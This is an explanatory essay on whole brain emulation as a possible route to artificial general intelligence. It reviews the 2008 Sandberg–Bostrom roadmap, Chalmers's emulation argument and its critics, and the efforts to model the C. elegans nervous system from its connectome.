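# Whole brain emulation as a route to artificial general intelligence, and whether a brain-based system would be organic

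## What it means to emulate a brain

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to copy a brain's workings into another medium, usually a computer, in enough detail that the copy behaves as the original did and for the same internal reasons. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford University, describes the basic idea as scanning a particular brain, building a software model from the scan, and running the model on suitable hardware. A working copy of a human brain would presumably have a human's abilities, which makes emulation a possible route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a human-made system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks a person can.

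Nobody has yet emulated a human or mouse brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Many of them want to run experiments on an emulated brain that would be impossible on a living one. Some want to test psychiatric and neurological treatments, and others hope to build AI systems so similar to people that they would be easier to align with human values. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that he started with that last hope but has become less certain of it, given how fast AI has developed.

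### Neurons, synapses and chemical signals

A neuron is a cell specialised for passing on signals. A human brain has about 86 billion of them, a mouse brain about 70 million and a fruit fly brain about 140,000, while the roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 in its whole nervous system. A typical neuron has a tree of short branches that collect signals and one long fibre, the axon, that carries signals away. The small voltage across the cell's outer membrane shifts as charged atoms flow through protein pores called ion channels. Incoming signals push this voltage up or down. If it passes a threshold, many channels open at once and a pulse lasting about a millisecond, called a spike or action potential, runs along the axon. A given neuron's spikes all look much alike, so their timing and frequency matter most.

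Axons meet other neurons at synapses. At most synapses, a gap of 20 to 30 nanometres separates the two cells, and an arriving spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which crosses the gap and makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. Some neurons also connect through gap junctions, channels that let current pass directly from cell to cell. Synapses differ in strength, so a spike may change the receiving cell's voltage slightly or substantially depending on the synapse. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses.

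The connections between neurons, called synapses, form, strengthen, weaken and disappear over time. Neuroscientists call this plasticity and think it underlies learning and memory. The changes can last from seconds to years.

Neuromodulation is a slower and more diffuse kind of signalling, in which chemicals such as dopamine and small proteins called neuropeptides can act on many cells at once and change how a whole circuit responds. Hunger, for instance, can alter an animal's response to a smell without changing its wiring. A connectome does not show which of these chemicals are present at a given moment, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that the available sensors detect only a small fraction of the hundreds of known modulatory signals.

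How much of this a copy needs is an open question. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe the state of the brain's network by ion concentrations, receptor densities and the phosphate tags cells attach to proteins, among other things. Hormones and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) may also matter.

### Three steps from a brain to a model

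Researchers have to record activity before they map structure, because mapping destroys the tissue. Electrodes inserted in the living animal record individual spikes with millisecond precision, but usually from only hundreds to a few thousand neurons. Researchers can also engineer neurons to glow when active and film them through a microscope. The most common version, calcium imaging, can record up to about a million neurons in mouse cortex, but typically at 1 to 30 frames a second, which is too slow to separate individual spikes in many kinds of neuron. Voltage imaging is faster but so far covers fewer cells. Researchers have come closest to a complete recording in the larval zebrafish, a transparent animal with about 100,000 neurons, where they have recorded roughly 80% of the brain.

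Passive recordings of neural activity are often not enough, since many different models can fit the same recording, so researchers also intervene. With optogenetics, for example, they use light to switch chosen neurons on or off and see which others respond, which gives evidence of cause rather than correlation.

After the animal's death, researchers fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces every neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the errors, mostly places where the software has split one neuron in two or merged two into one. The result is a connectome, but electron microscopy reveals little about the molecules at each synapse, which help determine the synapse's strength. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that a light microscope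 can resolve its details, preserves molecular labels and may provide some of this missing information.

Dead tissue does have the great advantage that a laboratory can image it for months, whereas a recording has to capture a whole brain at once, at speed, in a moving animal. Zanichelli and colleagues expect maps of ever-larger brains to become feasible while recordings from those brains stay partial, so that modellers will have to infer much of what neurons do from how they look and connect.

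In the last step, researchers turn the data into a running model. Each neuron becomes a set of equations, and the connectome specifies which equations feed into which. The equations can be very simple. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron adds up its inputs, loses charge over time, and fires and resets when it reaches a threshold. Much more detailed models divide each cell into compartments and track its ion channels separately. Nobody can measure every neuron in a large brain individually. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* suggests listing the types of neuron and building one model for each, since neurons of the same type generally behave alike, presumably because their ion channels are distributed alike.

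The modellers then tune the remaining numbers until the model's activity resembles the recordings, and test it on recordings they held back. They can also test it through embodiment, which means giving it a simulated or robotic body so that its outputs move the body and the movement changes its inputs. A mismatch in either test shows that something is missing from the model, but often doesn't show what. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a companion to the longer report, identifies the quantity and quality of experimental data, not hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models.

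### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computer science, where an emulator is a program that reproduces the low-level operations of another machine so that software written for that machine runs as it did before. Sandberg and Bostrom adopted the term and distinguished it from simulation, which matches a system's outputs but need not run the same internal causal processes, as an emulation does at some chosen level of detail.

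They also give a stricter version. Take a system with an internal state x(t). A rule f determines the next state from the current state and the inputs I, and a rule g turns the state into outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state X(t) and its own rules F and G. It simulates the system if, given the same inputs and a closely matching starting state, it produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It also emulates the system if each of its states can be paired with exactly one state of the original so that F is the same rule as the original's f. For example, a program that looks up products in a stored table can simulate a machine that multiplies by repeated addition, since it gives the same outputs, but it does not emulate the machine because it skips the intermediate sums.

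If this definition is taken literally, brains probably can't be emulated. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny error in the starting state grows until the copy behaves differently from the original. But brains function despite their own noise, so a softer standard would require only that the model's errors be smaller than that noise. The copy might then behave differently from the original, but only in ways the original could have behaved.

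Emulating a brain requires choosing a level of detail to reproduce. An emulator of an old computer reproduces the contents of its memory and the operations of its processor, but ignores the voltages in its circuits because the computer's engineers made them irrelevant to the software. Nobody designed the brain, so experiments have to determine whether it has a comparable level below which the details stop mattering.

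Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model learns the statistical patterns of the text and may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely generate a plausible but made-up answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. They differ because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, and a great many different brains could have produced the same pages. The example is a thought experiment, and it assumes that the emulation has copied whatever physical traces hold the memory. It also concerns what Sandberg and Bostrom call a person emulation, a copy of one particular mind, which requires more than a model of a generic human brain.

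Most current AI is only loosely inspired by the brain. Schons compares it with an aeroplane, which flies without copying a bird's feathers and muscles. An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections, an idea its inventors borrowed from neuroscience. The weights usually start out random, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit the training data. In an emulation, the wiring comes from measurements of an animal. Brain modellers also use machine learning to fit their parameters, but their models must match anatomy and recorded activity as well as behaviour.

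The use of these terms varies somewhat, even within one author's work. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons describes language models as successful brain simulations, and he says much the same in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. But in *Building Brains on a Computer*, he denies that they are brain simulators because their architecture differs from the brain's. By the definitions above, a different architecture is a reason to deny that language models are emulations, but it does not settle whether they are simulations.

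A digital twin falls between the two. It is a model fitted to recordings to predict a brain's activity, and it need not copy the brain's wiring. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* describes a scale on which how faithful such a model can be depends on how fine, complete and updatable its measurements are, not just on how many neurons it contains.

### The minimum for an emulation

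Every model leaves something out, so the field needs a minimum standard for what counts as an emulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies the report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), lists five requirements for a "minimal brain emulation". In his guide, Schons proposes a higher standard, which he calls a biologically faithful emulation. He presents it as a working definition because there is no official one.

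| Feature | Minimal (Zanichelli and colleagues) | Biologically faithful (Schons) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons covered | Approximately all | All |
| Wiring | Accurate connectome at the level of synapses | Verified wiring diagram |
| Cell types | Diverse | Diverse, including non-neural cells |
| Neuron model | At least point neurons, which have no shape or parts | Detailed neurons with many compartments |
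| Timing | Timescale of spikes | Milliseconds |
| Plasticity | Not required | Full growth and pruning of connections |
| Neuromodulation | Not required | Interacting systems with feedback |
| Body | Not required | Virtual body |

The omissions from the minimal list matter for general intelligence. A model of a human brain with fixed connections could meet all five requirements, but if learning depends on plasticity, it would be unable to learn anything lasting.

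Meeting the requirements also does not make a model accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues define faithfulness separately, as how closely a model's predictions match measurements from the real brain. A model could include every neuron and synapse and still predict badly because its synaptic strengths are wrong, while a digital twin could predict activity well without being an emulation.

"Whole brain" needs a threshold too, and the two versions of the 2025 work set different ones. The report sets it at 90% of the neurons in the target brain, and the website at 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. A 2024 fruit fly model with about 127,000 of the fly's roughly 140,000 neurons meets the 90% threshold but not the 95% one. Neuroscientists commonly call it a whole-brain model, and "whole brain" below refers to the 90% threshold.

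### Silicon, living cells and the word "organic"

Nearly all work on emulation assumes that the copy will run on silicon, on either ordinary processors or purpose-built chips. The other medium is living cells. Biologists can grow human neurons from stem cells, as flat cultures or as small three-dimensional clusters (brain organoids). *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), from the 2025 Asilomar Conference, addresses the governance of organoids. Lab-grown neural tissue is made of the same material as a brain, but it is not an emulation, because nobody has arranged its connections to match those of an existing brain.

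People sometimes call brain-based systems of either kind "organic", but the word has no settled meaning in this context. It can have at least three senses. In the first, a system is organic if it consists of living cells, so a culture of neurons qualifies but a program does not. In the second, a system is organic if it derives from an organism, so a silicon model built from the scan of a fly's brain also qualifies. In the third and vaguest sense, a system is organic if it works as a living thing does. This may mean only that its parts exchange signals as neurons do, or it may mean that the system maintains and repairs itself and takes in energy to stay alive, which cells do but a program running on a chip does not.

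## The 2008 roadmap and the argument that a copied brain would be generally intelligent

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap after a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007, where specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology discussed what emulating a human brain would require. The participants set aside ethics and the philosophy of mind. Sandberg and Bostrom call the report a first draft and adopt the computer scientist Nick Szabo's rule that people designing a technology that does not yet exist should list their untested assumptions and propose experiments to test them. The WBE (whole brain emulation) Roadmap update group is preparing a revised version.

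### The roadmap's assumptions

The most important assumption is what the roadmap calls scale separation, which means that a model can leave out the details below some level because a simpler rule can summarise their effects on the larger scale. Physicists, for example, can predict how the light in a laser grows and fades without following each atom. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation, because nobody can predict the large swirls without simulating the small ones.

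Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has at least one such cut-off between single atoms and the whole organ, and they accept that emulation is infeasible if the brain has none. One candidate is the synapse, where a simple rule for how signals and synaptic strengths change might replace the detailed chemistry. Another is between individual molecules and their concentrations. They think minicolumns, small groups of neurons in the cortex, are less likely to work as a model's basic units.

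They also assume that it is possible to understand the parts at the chosen level well enough to model them accurately, and to build a computer that can run the resulting model. Brain activity must also be computable, meaning that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) could calculate it, or any uncomputable part must make no difference to behaviour.

Finally, they assume brain-centredness, meaning that accurate behaviour requires a model of the brain and some parts of the body, but not the entire body. The spinal cord is probably one of those parts, since it also learns. A copied brain attached to a generic spinal cord might need months of subjective time to regain control of its body. But a human spinal cord has only about 13.5 million neurons, so including it would require little extra computing power. They estimate that a simulated body and a convincing environment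 would together need less than a thousandth of the computing power needed for even a fairly simple model of the brain's neurons.

### Levels of detail and their cost

Sandberg and Bostrom sort possible models into eleven levels, adapting a scheme that John Fiala presented at the workshop. Level 1 consists of abstract modules of the kind found in early AI programs. Level 2 represents whole brain regions and their connections, and level 3 represents populations of neurons by their average activity. Level 4 represents individual spiking neurons, as in the leaky integrate-and-fire model. Level 5 adds ion channels and the voltages in separate compartments of each cell, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites (the small molecules of a cell's chemistry). Levels 7 to 9 add, in turn, proteins, the states of protein complexes, and the positions of those complexes in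 the cell. Level 10 tracks single molecules, and level 11 includes quantum interactions between them.

Abstract models need little computing power, but building one requires a good theory of what each part of the brain does. Molecular models need much less theory and vastly more computing. The roadmap's estimates for a human brain show how steeply the cost rises:

| Level | What the model adds | Memory (terabytes) | Processing (operations per second) | Earliest year for the memory | Earliest year for the processing |
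|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Spiking neurons, changing synapses | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2019 to 2042 |
| 5 | Ion channels, voltages, compartments | 10,000 | 10²² | 2019 | 2033 to 2068 |
| 6 | Chemical concentrations | 1 million | 10²⁵ | 2029 | 2044 to 2087 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 100 million | 10²⁷ | 2038 | 2052 to 2100 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2069 | 2111 to 2201 |

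Sandberg and Bostrom calculate the processing figures by multiplying the number of items in the model by the operations each one needs per time step and the number of steps per second. At level 4, for example, they count 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations each and 1,000 steps a second. The product is 10¹⁹, ten times the printed figure. On the trends they use, correcting the error would delay the date by only about four to six years.

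The dates are for hardware costing $1 million and assume that computing keeps getting cheaper at its historical rate. The earlier year in each range is based on the price trend for supercomputers, and the later year on the trend for ordinary computers. A budget of $1 billion would bring the processing dates forward by 11 to 19 years. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that if level 5 is detailed enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century. This conclusion covers only the computers, and someone could own a sufficiently powerful machine for decades without having a scan to run on it, or without knowing how to turn the scan into a model.

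An informal poll at the workshop favoured levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about abstract models, and two thought the first emulations might need details from level 8 or 9, even if later ones could mostly run at level 4 or 5. Fiala thought level 4 was the least detailed level that could capture what distinguishes one brain from another, but that a model would probably need level 6 or a more detailed one to capture everything that ion channels and proteins contribute to the brain's computations.

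The poll is weak evidence because it recorded the opinions of a small group, not experimental results. Sandberg and Bostrom propose settling the matter by modelling small pieces of nervous system at several levels of detail. Researchers would start with the most detailed model they can run, remove detail step by step, and see when the behaviour changes.

### The emulation argument

The philosopher David Chalmers uses the prospect of brain emulation to argue that human-level AI is coming. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defines AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is close to what most people mean by AGI. His argument has three premises:

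1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.

He concludes that there will be AI before long unless a "defeater" prevents it, meaning a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate effort to stop the research. By "before long" he means within centuries, which is a much weaker claim than the forecasts of a few decades that he attributes to other writers.

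Unlike other routes to AI, emulation does not require anyone to work out what intelligence is. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that the main obstacle to human-level AI was software, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Emulation would get around this obstacle by copying a brain, which already contains those algorithms. Sandberg's *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (2013) describes this as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it".

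Sandberg and Bostrom illustrate the point with brain rhythms. Suppose synchronised rhythms join separate features, such as a colour and a shape, into a single perceived object. If these rhythms arise from the properties of neurons and their connections, accurate model neurons will produce them too, even if the modellers have never heard of the theory. The modellers do need a complete inventory of the parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment.

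They also need some understanding of the brain as a whole. They need a theory of which properties matter to know what to scan for, and some knowledge of normal brain activity to tell whether the model works. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge both points. Emulation therefore replaces one very hard theoretical problem with many smaller ones, which might or might not be easier in total.

### Non-computable physics

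Chalmers calls the brain a machine in the sense that, like other organs, it is made of parts that follow laws, both individually and in how they interact. Someone could deny this by holding that a non-physical mind intervenes in the brain's workings. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this strong form of it, though he does not regard the matter as settled.

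Another objection is that a computer could not calculate what the brain does, even though the brain obeys physical laws. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose draw on Gödel's theorem, which implies that any consistent program for proving statements of arithmetic will fail to prove some true ones. They argue that human mathematicians can see that such statements are true, so human thought cannot consist of running a program. Critics reply that mathematicians would need to know that their own reasoning is consistent, which nobody has established. Penrose also proposes that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce.

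Chalmers replies that a brain of this kind would still be a mechanism, and that engineers could build an artificial system that uses the same quantum processes. This preserves the premise that the brain is a machine, but it makes the second premise harder to defend, because the copy would need hardware that nobody knows how to build. The estimates in the table would also no longer apply.

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that Penrose is probably wrong about the brain. They cite the physicist Max Tegmark's calculations that the relevant quantum states in brain tissue would break down within 10⁻¹³ seconds, about ten orders of magnitude too fast to affect neural activity. Supporters of the quantum hypothesis answer that some mechanism might protect these states, which they often locate in microtubules, protein filaments inside cells. If each of the roughly 10¹⁶ microtubules in the brain's neurons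 stored one quantum bit, no ordinary computer could emulate them. But neuroscientists have not found any feature of the brain that seems to need a quantum explanation, and Sandberg and Bostrom rate it "very unlikely" that an emulation would have to include quantum computation.

A related doubt is that the brain works with continuous quantities while computers work with discrete ones. A system that used infinitely precise quantities could in theory calculate things that no Turing machine can, but noise limits how much of that precision could matter. Storing a signal with M bits gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 20 log₁₀(2ᴹ) decibels, or 6 decibels per bit. Recordings of the brain's electric fields typically show fluctuations of millivolts over background noise of tens of microvolts, a ratio of roughly a hundred to one, or 40 decibels. Seven bits would match that, and more would mostly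 record the noise more precisely.

These replies make non-computability an unlikely problem, but experiments could still change that. A human ability that provably no Turing machine could have would refute the assumption of computability. A long series of careful emulations that failed for no identifiable reason would be weaker evidence against it.

### Scale separation and brain chemistry

Chalmers defends the second premise partly by arguing from physics that if people can simulate microscopic processes as closely as they like, they can simulate any machine made of such processes. This may be true in principle, but even on the faster trend, $1 million would not buy a computer able to simulate every molecule in a brain until 2111. Emulating a brain sooner therefore depends on scale separation.

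There is some evidence that the brain does not separate cleanly into levels. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced a sensory decision, so small disturbances can sometimes grow into differences in behaviour. This alone does not rule out emulation, because the brain's own noise can also change a decision, and a copy that sometimes chooses differently can be just as intelligent as the original. A bigger problem would be a small-scale process that systematically shapes behaviour and that no simpler rule can summarise.

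Sandberg and Bostrom review the known processes that could complicate emulation, including electric fields that act on neighbouring cells, chemicals that diffuse through the tissue, and the growth of new neurons. They consider most of these manageable. Glia, for example, might increase the storage needed at least tenfold, but they work much more slowly than neurons and so would add less to the processing needed.

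A more serious problem is that most proposed scanning methods would destroy the brain's momentary pattern of activity. But patients have woken from comas, and people have recovered from near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity temporarily stopped, with their identity apparently intact. So the brain's lasting structure seems to hold most of what matters, although a copy would probably not remember the time just before the scan.

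In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues that copying a person's connectome would not copy their psychology. He thinks the brain's chemistry is reason enough for doubt. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, neuromodulators affect every neuron and synapse. In people, drugs can quickly cause sleep, excitement or hallucinations, probably without changing the wiring, and hormones such as testosterone also affect behaviour.

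Mandelbaum concludes that supporters of emulation face a dilemma. They could accept what he calls the biological theory of consciousness, on which conscious experience depends on the brain's specific biological machinery, so a computer copy would lack it. Or they could say that the mind depends on how the brain is organised, but at a level below the neuron, perhaps far below. Emulation would then need vastly more data and lose its supposed advantage of being nearer than other routes. He contrasts this with a 2014 estimate by Sandberg that gave emulation a 50% chance of arriving by 2064.

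The economist Robin Hanson, who took part in the 2007 workshop, answers that none of this is new. In *J. Phil. Critique of Ems* ("ems" is his word for emulations), he writes that every discussion of the subject he has seen in over three decades has considered how much detail inside the neuron a copy would need, and that nearly everyone expected that the wiring alone would not be enough. The roadmap supports him. Sandberg and Bostrom call it "probably crucial" to model all modulatory interactions, and their level 5 already includes the state of these signals.

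Mandelbaum argues well that copying the connectome alone would not be enough, but his evidence does not show that a copy must include single molecules. A hormone or a drug generally acts through its concentration, which a level 6 model would include. His argument is stronger as a warning that emulation could take a long time. Sandberg and Bostrom describe the extra software needed for unknown neuromodulators as a minor problem, but they also call measuring and modelling all the interactions involved "a sizeable challenge". In 2008, neuroscientists knew of more than 200 neuromodulators and expected to find others.

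### From a working copy to general intelligence

The third premise is close to true by definition. An emulation in Chalmers's sense behaves approximately as a human does, so it will pass any behavioural test of human-level intelligence. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that such a system might still have no mind. Chalmers disagrees, but he avoids the dispute here by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. His conclusion is therefore about what the copy could do, and whether it would be conscious remains open.

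A running model could still fall well short of this standard. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a "functional" emulation, which produces basic brain activity such as the patterns of sleep and waking, from a "species generic" one, which has the full range of human behaviour and the full capacity to learn. General intelligence requires at least a species-generic emulation. An "individual" emulation, which would also keep most of one person's memories and skills, is not necessary, but it would be more useful at first because nobody would have to educate it.

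Mandelbaum doubts that the copy would do anything. He suggests that wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so a copy without feelings might have no desires. On many theories, a state counts as a belief only if it can combine with desires to produce action, so the copy might have no beliefs either. It would then be a giant calculator that nobody could motivate or understand.

Hanson replies that, by definition, an emulation has the same outputs as the original brain. It would do its job and claim to enjoy or resent it, and an employer could train and reward it like anyone else. Employers, he argues, have never needed to know whether their workers' motivations are real. A commenter on his post objects that he has misread the paper, since Mandelbaum describes a copy that behaves differently from the original, such as a sluggish copy of an energetic person.

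The disagreement seems to be mostly about what has been copied. If modellers omit the chemistry of motivation, the copy may well be sluggish or inert, but it would then not behave as a human does, so it would not be an emulation in Chalmers's sense. If they include the chemistry and the model is accurate, the copy will act as a motivated person acts, whether or not it feels anything. Mandelbaum's objection is therefore a further reason to doubt that a connectome is enough, but not a separate reason to doubt that a complete emulation would be intelligent.

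The copy would also need something to perceive and act on. Volunteers deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual problems within a few days, and an emulated person might too. Some philosophers hold that the body is part of the mind. Mandelbaum does not consider this a serious obstacle, because anyone able to copy a whole brain could presumably give it simulated senses, limbs and objects to interact with.

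### Speed and copying

Once a brain model exists as software, its owner can copy it like any other file. The brain has to be scanned and modeled only once, and each additional copy needs only memory and processing power.

The owner of an emulated brain could also speed it up. At level 5, the model advances in 10,000 steps for each second of simulated time, so a computer that completes them in a tenth of a second runs the brain at ten times its natural speed. Communication delays between processors limit this speed. The fastest axons carry a signal across the brain in about a millisecond. Light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so processors running the model in real time could be that far apart without adding delays longer than the brain's own. At a thousand times natural speed, they would have to be within 300 metres of each other.

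Early emulations could be slow. In 2006, researchers simulated 22 million neurons, each with six compartments, on an IBM supercomputer, and one second of activity took 5,942 seconds to compute. Sandberg and Bostrom still think early emulations will probably run at close to real time, but they expect slower ones if computing power is the bottleneck.

Running an emulation faster or copying it does not affect whether the original emulation is generally intelligent. An emulated human running as slowly as the 2006 simulation would need about four days to give a one-minute answer, but the answer could be as good as the original person's. A million fast copies of a mouse brain would have only the abilities of mice. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent for this reason. He also points out that, beyond a certain point, improving an emulation makes it more like the original but no more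 intelligent. Researchers would need another method to go beyond human intelligence, although large groups of fast copies might help them find it.

How quickly such groups could appear depends on which technology matures last. If computing power is the bottleneck, Sandberg and Bostrom expect emulations of larger and larger animals to come first, giving society time to prepare. If computers are already powerful enough when researchers solve the last problem in scanning or modelling, human emulation could arrive suddenly and run on relatively small machines, so many copies might be affordable almost from the start.

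These advantages depend on the emulation being software. A brain copied in living cells might be just as intelligent, but its neurons would work at biological speeds, and making another one would mean growing and wiring the tissue again.

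## The roundworm: a complete wiring diagram without a complete copy

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, and neuroscientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. If such a map, called a connectome, were enough to copy a nervous system, the worm would probably have been the first animal copied. Researchers have built several models of it that crawl, but none reproduces everything the worm does.

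### The 1986 connectome

The worm crawls forwards and backwards, follows gradients of salt and temperature, searches for food when its supply runs out, and has sleep-like states. It can also learn, for example, to approach a smell it has encountered with food. Its body is transparent, so researchers can film its neurons and switch them on with light while it is alive. They can also recognise the same neuron in different worms, which lets them combine data from many animals. Ordinary computers are powerful enough to run a model of the worm, so a lack of computing power isn't the reason there is no complete copy.

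White and colleagues published the connectome in 1986, after about 15 years of work. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and could not handle the task, so they traced the neurons by hand on printed microscope images with coloured pens, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. White's team found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles.

The map was a composite of five animals: three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and an adult male. It also had a major gap among the neurons of the ventral nerve cord, which runs along the worm's underside. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011), researchers had filled this gap by assuming, without justification, that some neurons were representative of others.

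Researchers have since mapped about ten individual worms. The general layout is very consistent, but up to 40 or 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two hermaphrodites of the same age. The worms behave much alike, so either many connections matter little or differences in one place compensate for differences in another.

### OpenWorm

OpenWorm, which began in 2011, is the best-known attempt to turn the connectome into a working animal. Sarma, Lee and colleagues describe its goal in *OpenWorm* (2018) as a detailed simulation of the whole worm, in which behaviour arises from models of ion channels, neurons, muscles and the surrounding fluid. By 2018 the project had more than 90 contributors in 16 countries, many of them professional software engineers, and no central funding.

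OpenWorm's software has two main parts. The first calculates the electrical activity of the neurons and muscles. The second, a physics simulation, turns the muscle activity into forces that bend a virtual body. In 2018 the body could move, but information flowed only from neurons to muscles, so nothing that happened to the body affected the nervous system. The modellers set the activity of the first neurons in the chain by hand.

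The modellers lacked data as well as money. Biologists had made direct electrical recordings from a small minority of the worm's ion channels, so the volunteers had to estimate the rest from similar channels in other species. Sarma and colleagues called the level of detail "inadequate for biological research". Their next goal was to reproduce a reflex that makes a worm crawling forwards reverse when tapped. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still credited OpenWorm with only basic locomotion. Following chemicals, following temperature and learning remained future goals.

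### Models that sense and move

Zhao and colleagues added the missing feedback in 2024 with BAAIWorm, which reuses some of OpenWorm's cell shapes and body model. Simulated sensory neurons detect a chemical in a virtual environment, other neurons process the signal, and 96 muscles move the body, which changes what the sensory neurons detect next. The virtual worm zigzags towards the chemical's source, much as a real worm does.

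BAAIWorm models 136 neurons, or 45% of the total, so it is not a whole-brain model by the 90% standard. Each model neuron is detailed, with compartments less than two micrometres long and 14 types of ion channel. Zhao and colleagues checked five of the model neurons against electrical recordings from real ones and assigned parameters to the others according to their function.

They set the properties of the synapses by optimising the network until its activity resembled recordings from real worms. They then compared how strongly the activity of each pair of neurons rose and fell together in the model and in the recordings. The mean squared error was 0.076, so a typical correlation was off by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Because they had tuned the network to resemble the recordings, we can learn little from this agreement about how far the wiring alone determines the activity.

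*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes BAAIWorm as a model of one kind of behaviour, not a digital twin of the complete nervous system. The model does not reproduce the worm's learning, sleep or response to temperature.

Other models cover more neurons in less detail. In *Dynamic Worm*, Shlizerman and Kim (2019) connected 279 simulated neurons to muscles and a body, and let outside forces on the body affect neural activity. The University of Washington thesis *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning* describes modWorm, a later system that combines the complete connectome with seven modules for processes such as muscle activity and feedback from the body's posture. The simulated worm crawls forwards or backwards when a user stimulates the appropriate neurons or pushes on its body.

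Some recent models simplify the worm to study one ability. *A neural network model that generates salt concentration memory-dependent chemotaxis* (2025) simulates a small circuit that steers the worm towards a remembered salt concentration, but it represents the worm as a single point moving at constant speed, turned by idealised neck muscles.

In *Ensemble dynamics and information flow deduction from whole-brain imaging data*, Toyoshima, Sato and colleagues (2024) used recordings of the worm's head neurons to try to work out how information passes between them. Also in 2024, Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. Their networks predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Extending this to 180 time steps, or roughly two minutes, would require recordings from about 8,400 worms if the current trend continued. These networks have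 no body and do not copy the worm's wiring, so they are digital twins rather than emulations.

Realistic movement is also weak evidence that a model works as the worm does. Many different networks can be tuned to produce the same movement, and researchers have used the worm's connectome to drive a simulated fly's body. A stricter test is to disturb one neuron in a real worm and see whether the model predicts how the others respond.

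### Activating one neuron at a time

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) collected the measurements for such a test. They engineered worms whose neurons become active under a particular light and glow more brightly when their calcium level rises. Coloured labels helped them identify each cell. They kept each worm awake but immobile, used a laser to activate one neuron for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, and recorded how the other neurons in the head responded. They repeated this with a different neuron every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes per worm.

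They tested 23,433 pairs of neurons in 113 worms, counting each direction separately, which covered 66% of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of the tested pairs (6%), activating the first neuron had an effect on the second that passed a strict statistical test. The true number is probably higher, since for many pairs there was too little evidence to decide either way.

A signal can reach a neuron through several intermediate cells, so Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network instead of simply comparing these effects with the number of synapses between two neurons. They took the connection strengths from the connectome and estimated from gene expression which connections excite and which inhibit. They then activated the simulated neurons one by one.

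Neuron pairs that the simulation predicted would respond strongly tended to have larger measured responses. But its predictions of response size were less accurate than assuming the average response for every pair (R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, was below zero). Some neurons responded strongly when the simulation predicted almost no response, while many pairs with a direct synapse reliably showed no effect.

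One possible explanation was that the simulation had the right connections but the wrong strengths and signs. Randi and colleagues tested this by fitting both to their measurements without adding connections. The agreement improved but was still poor.

They also tried to predict which neurons tend to be active together without stimulation. The measured effects predicted this better than either the synapse counts or the simulation, which suggests that the measurements contain information about the network that the wiring diagram lacks.

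The engineered worms in the experiment were so unhealthy that they crawled at only 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms, and their neurons might also behave differently. Some of the simulation's failure may come from its assumptions about timing and other parameters. But some directly connected pairs of neurons showed no effect, and that mismatch does not depend on any simulation.

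### Signals outside the synapses

Neurons can also communicate without a synapse, which is called extrasynaptic signalling. They release neuropeptides and some other chemicals from small packets called dense-core vesicles, and these chemicals spread through the fluid between cells. Any neuron with a matching receptor can respond, even if it doesn't touch the neuron that released them.

The worm makes over 300 neuropeptides, and biologists have identified 461 pairings between a neuropeptide and a receptor. Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the worm that included them.

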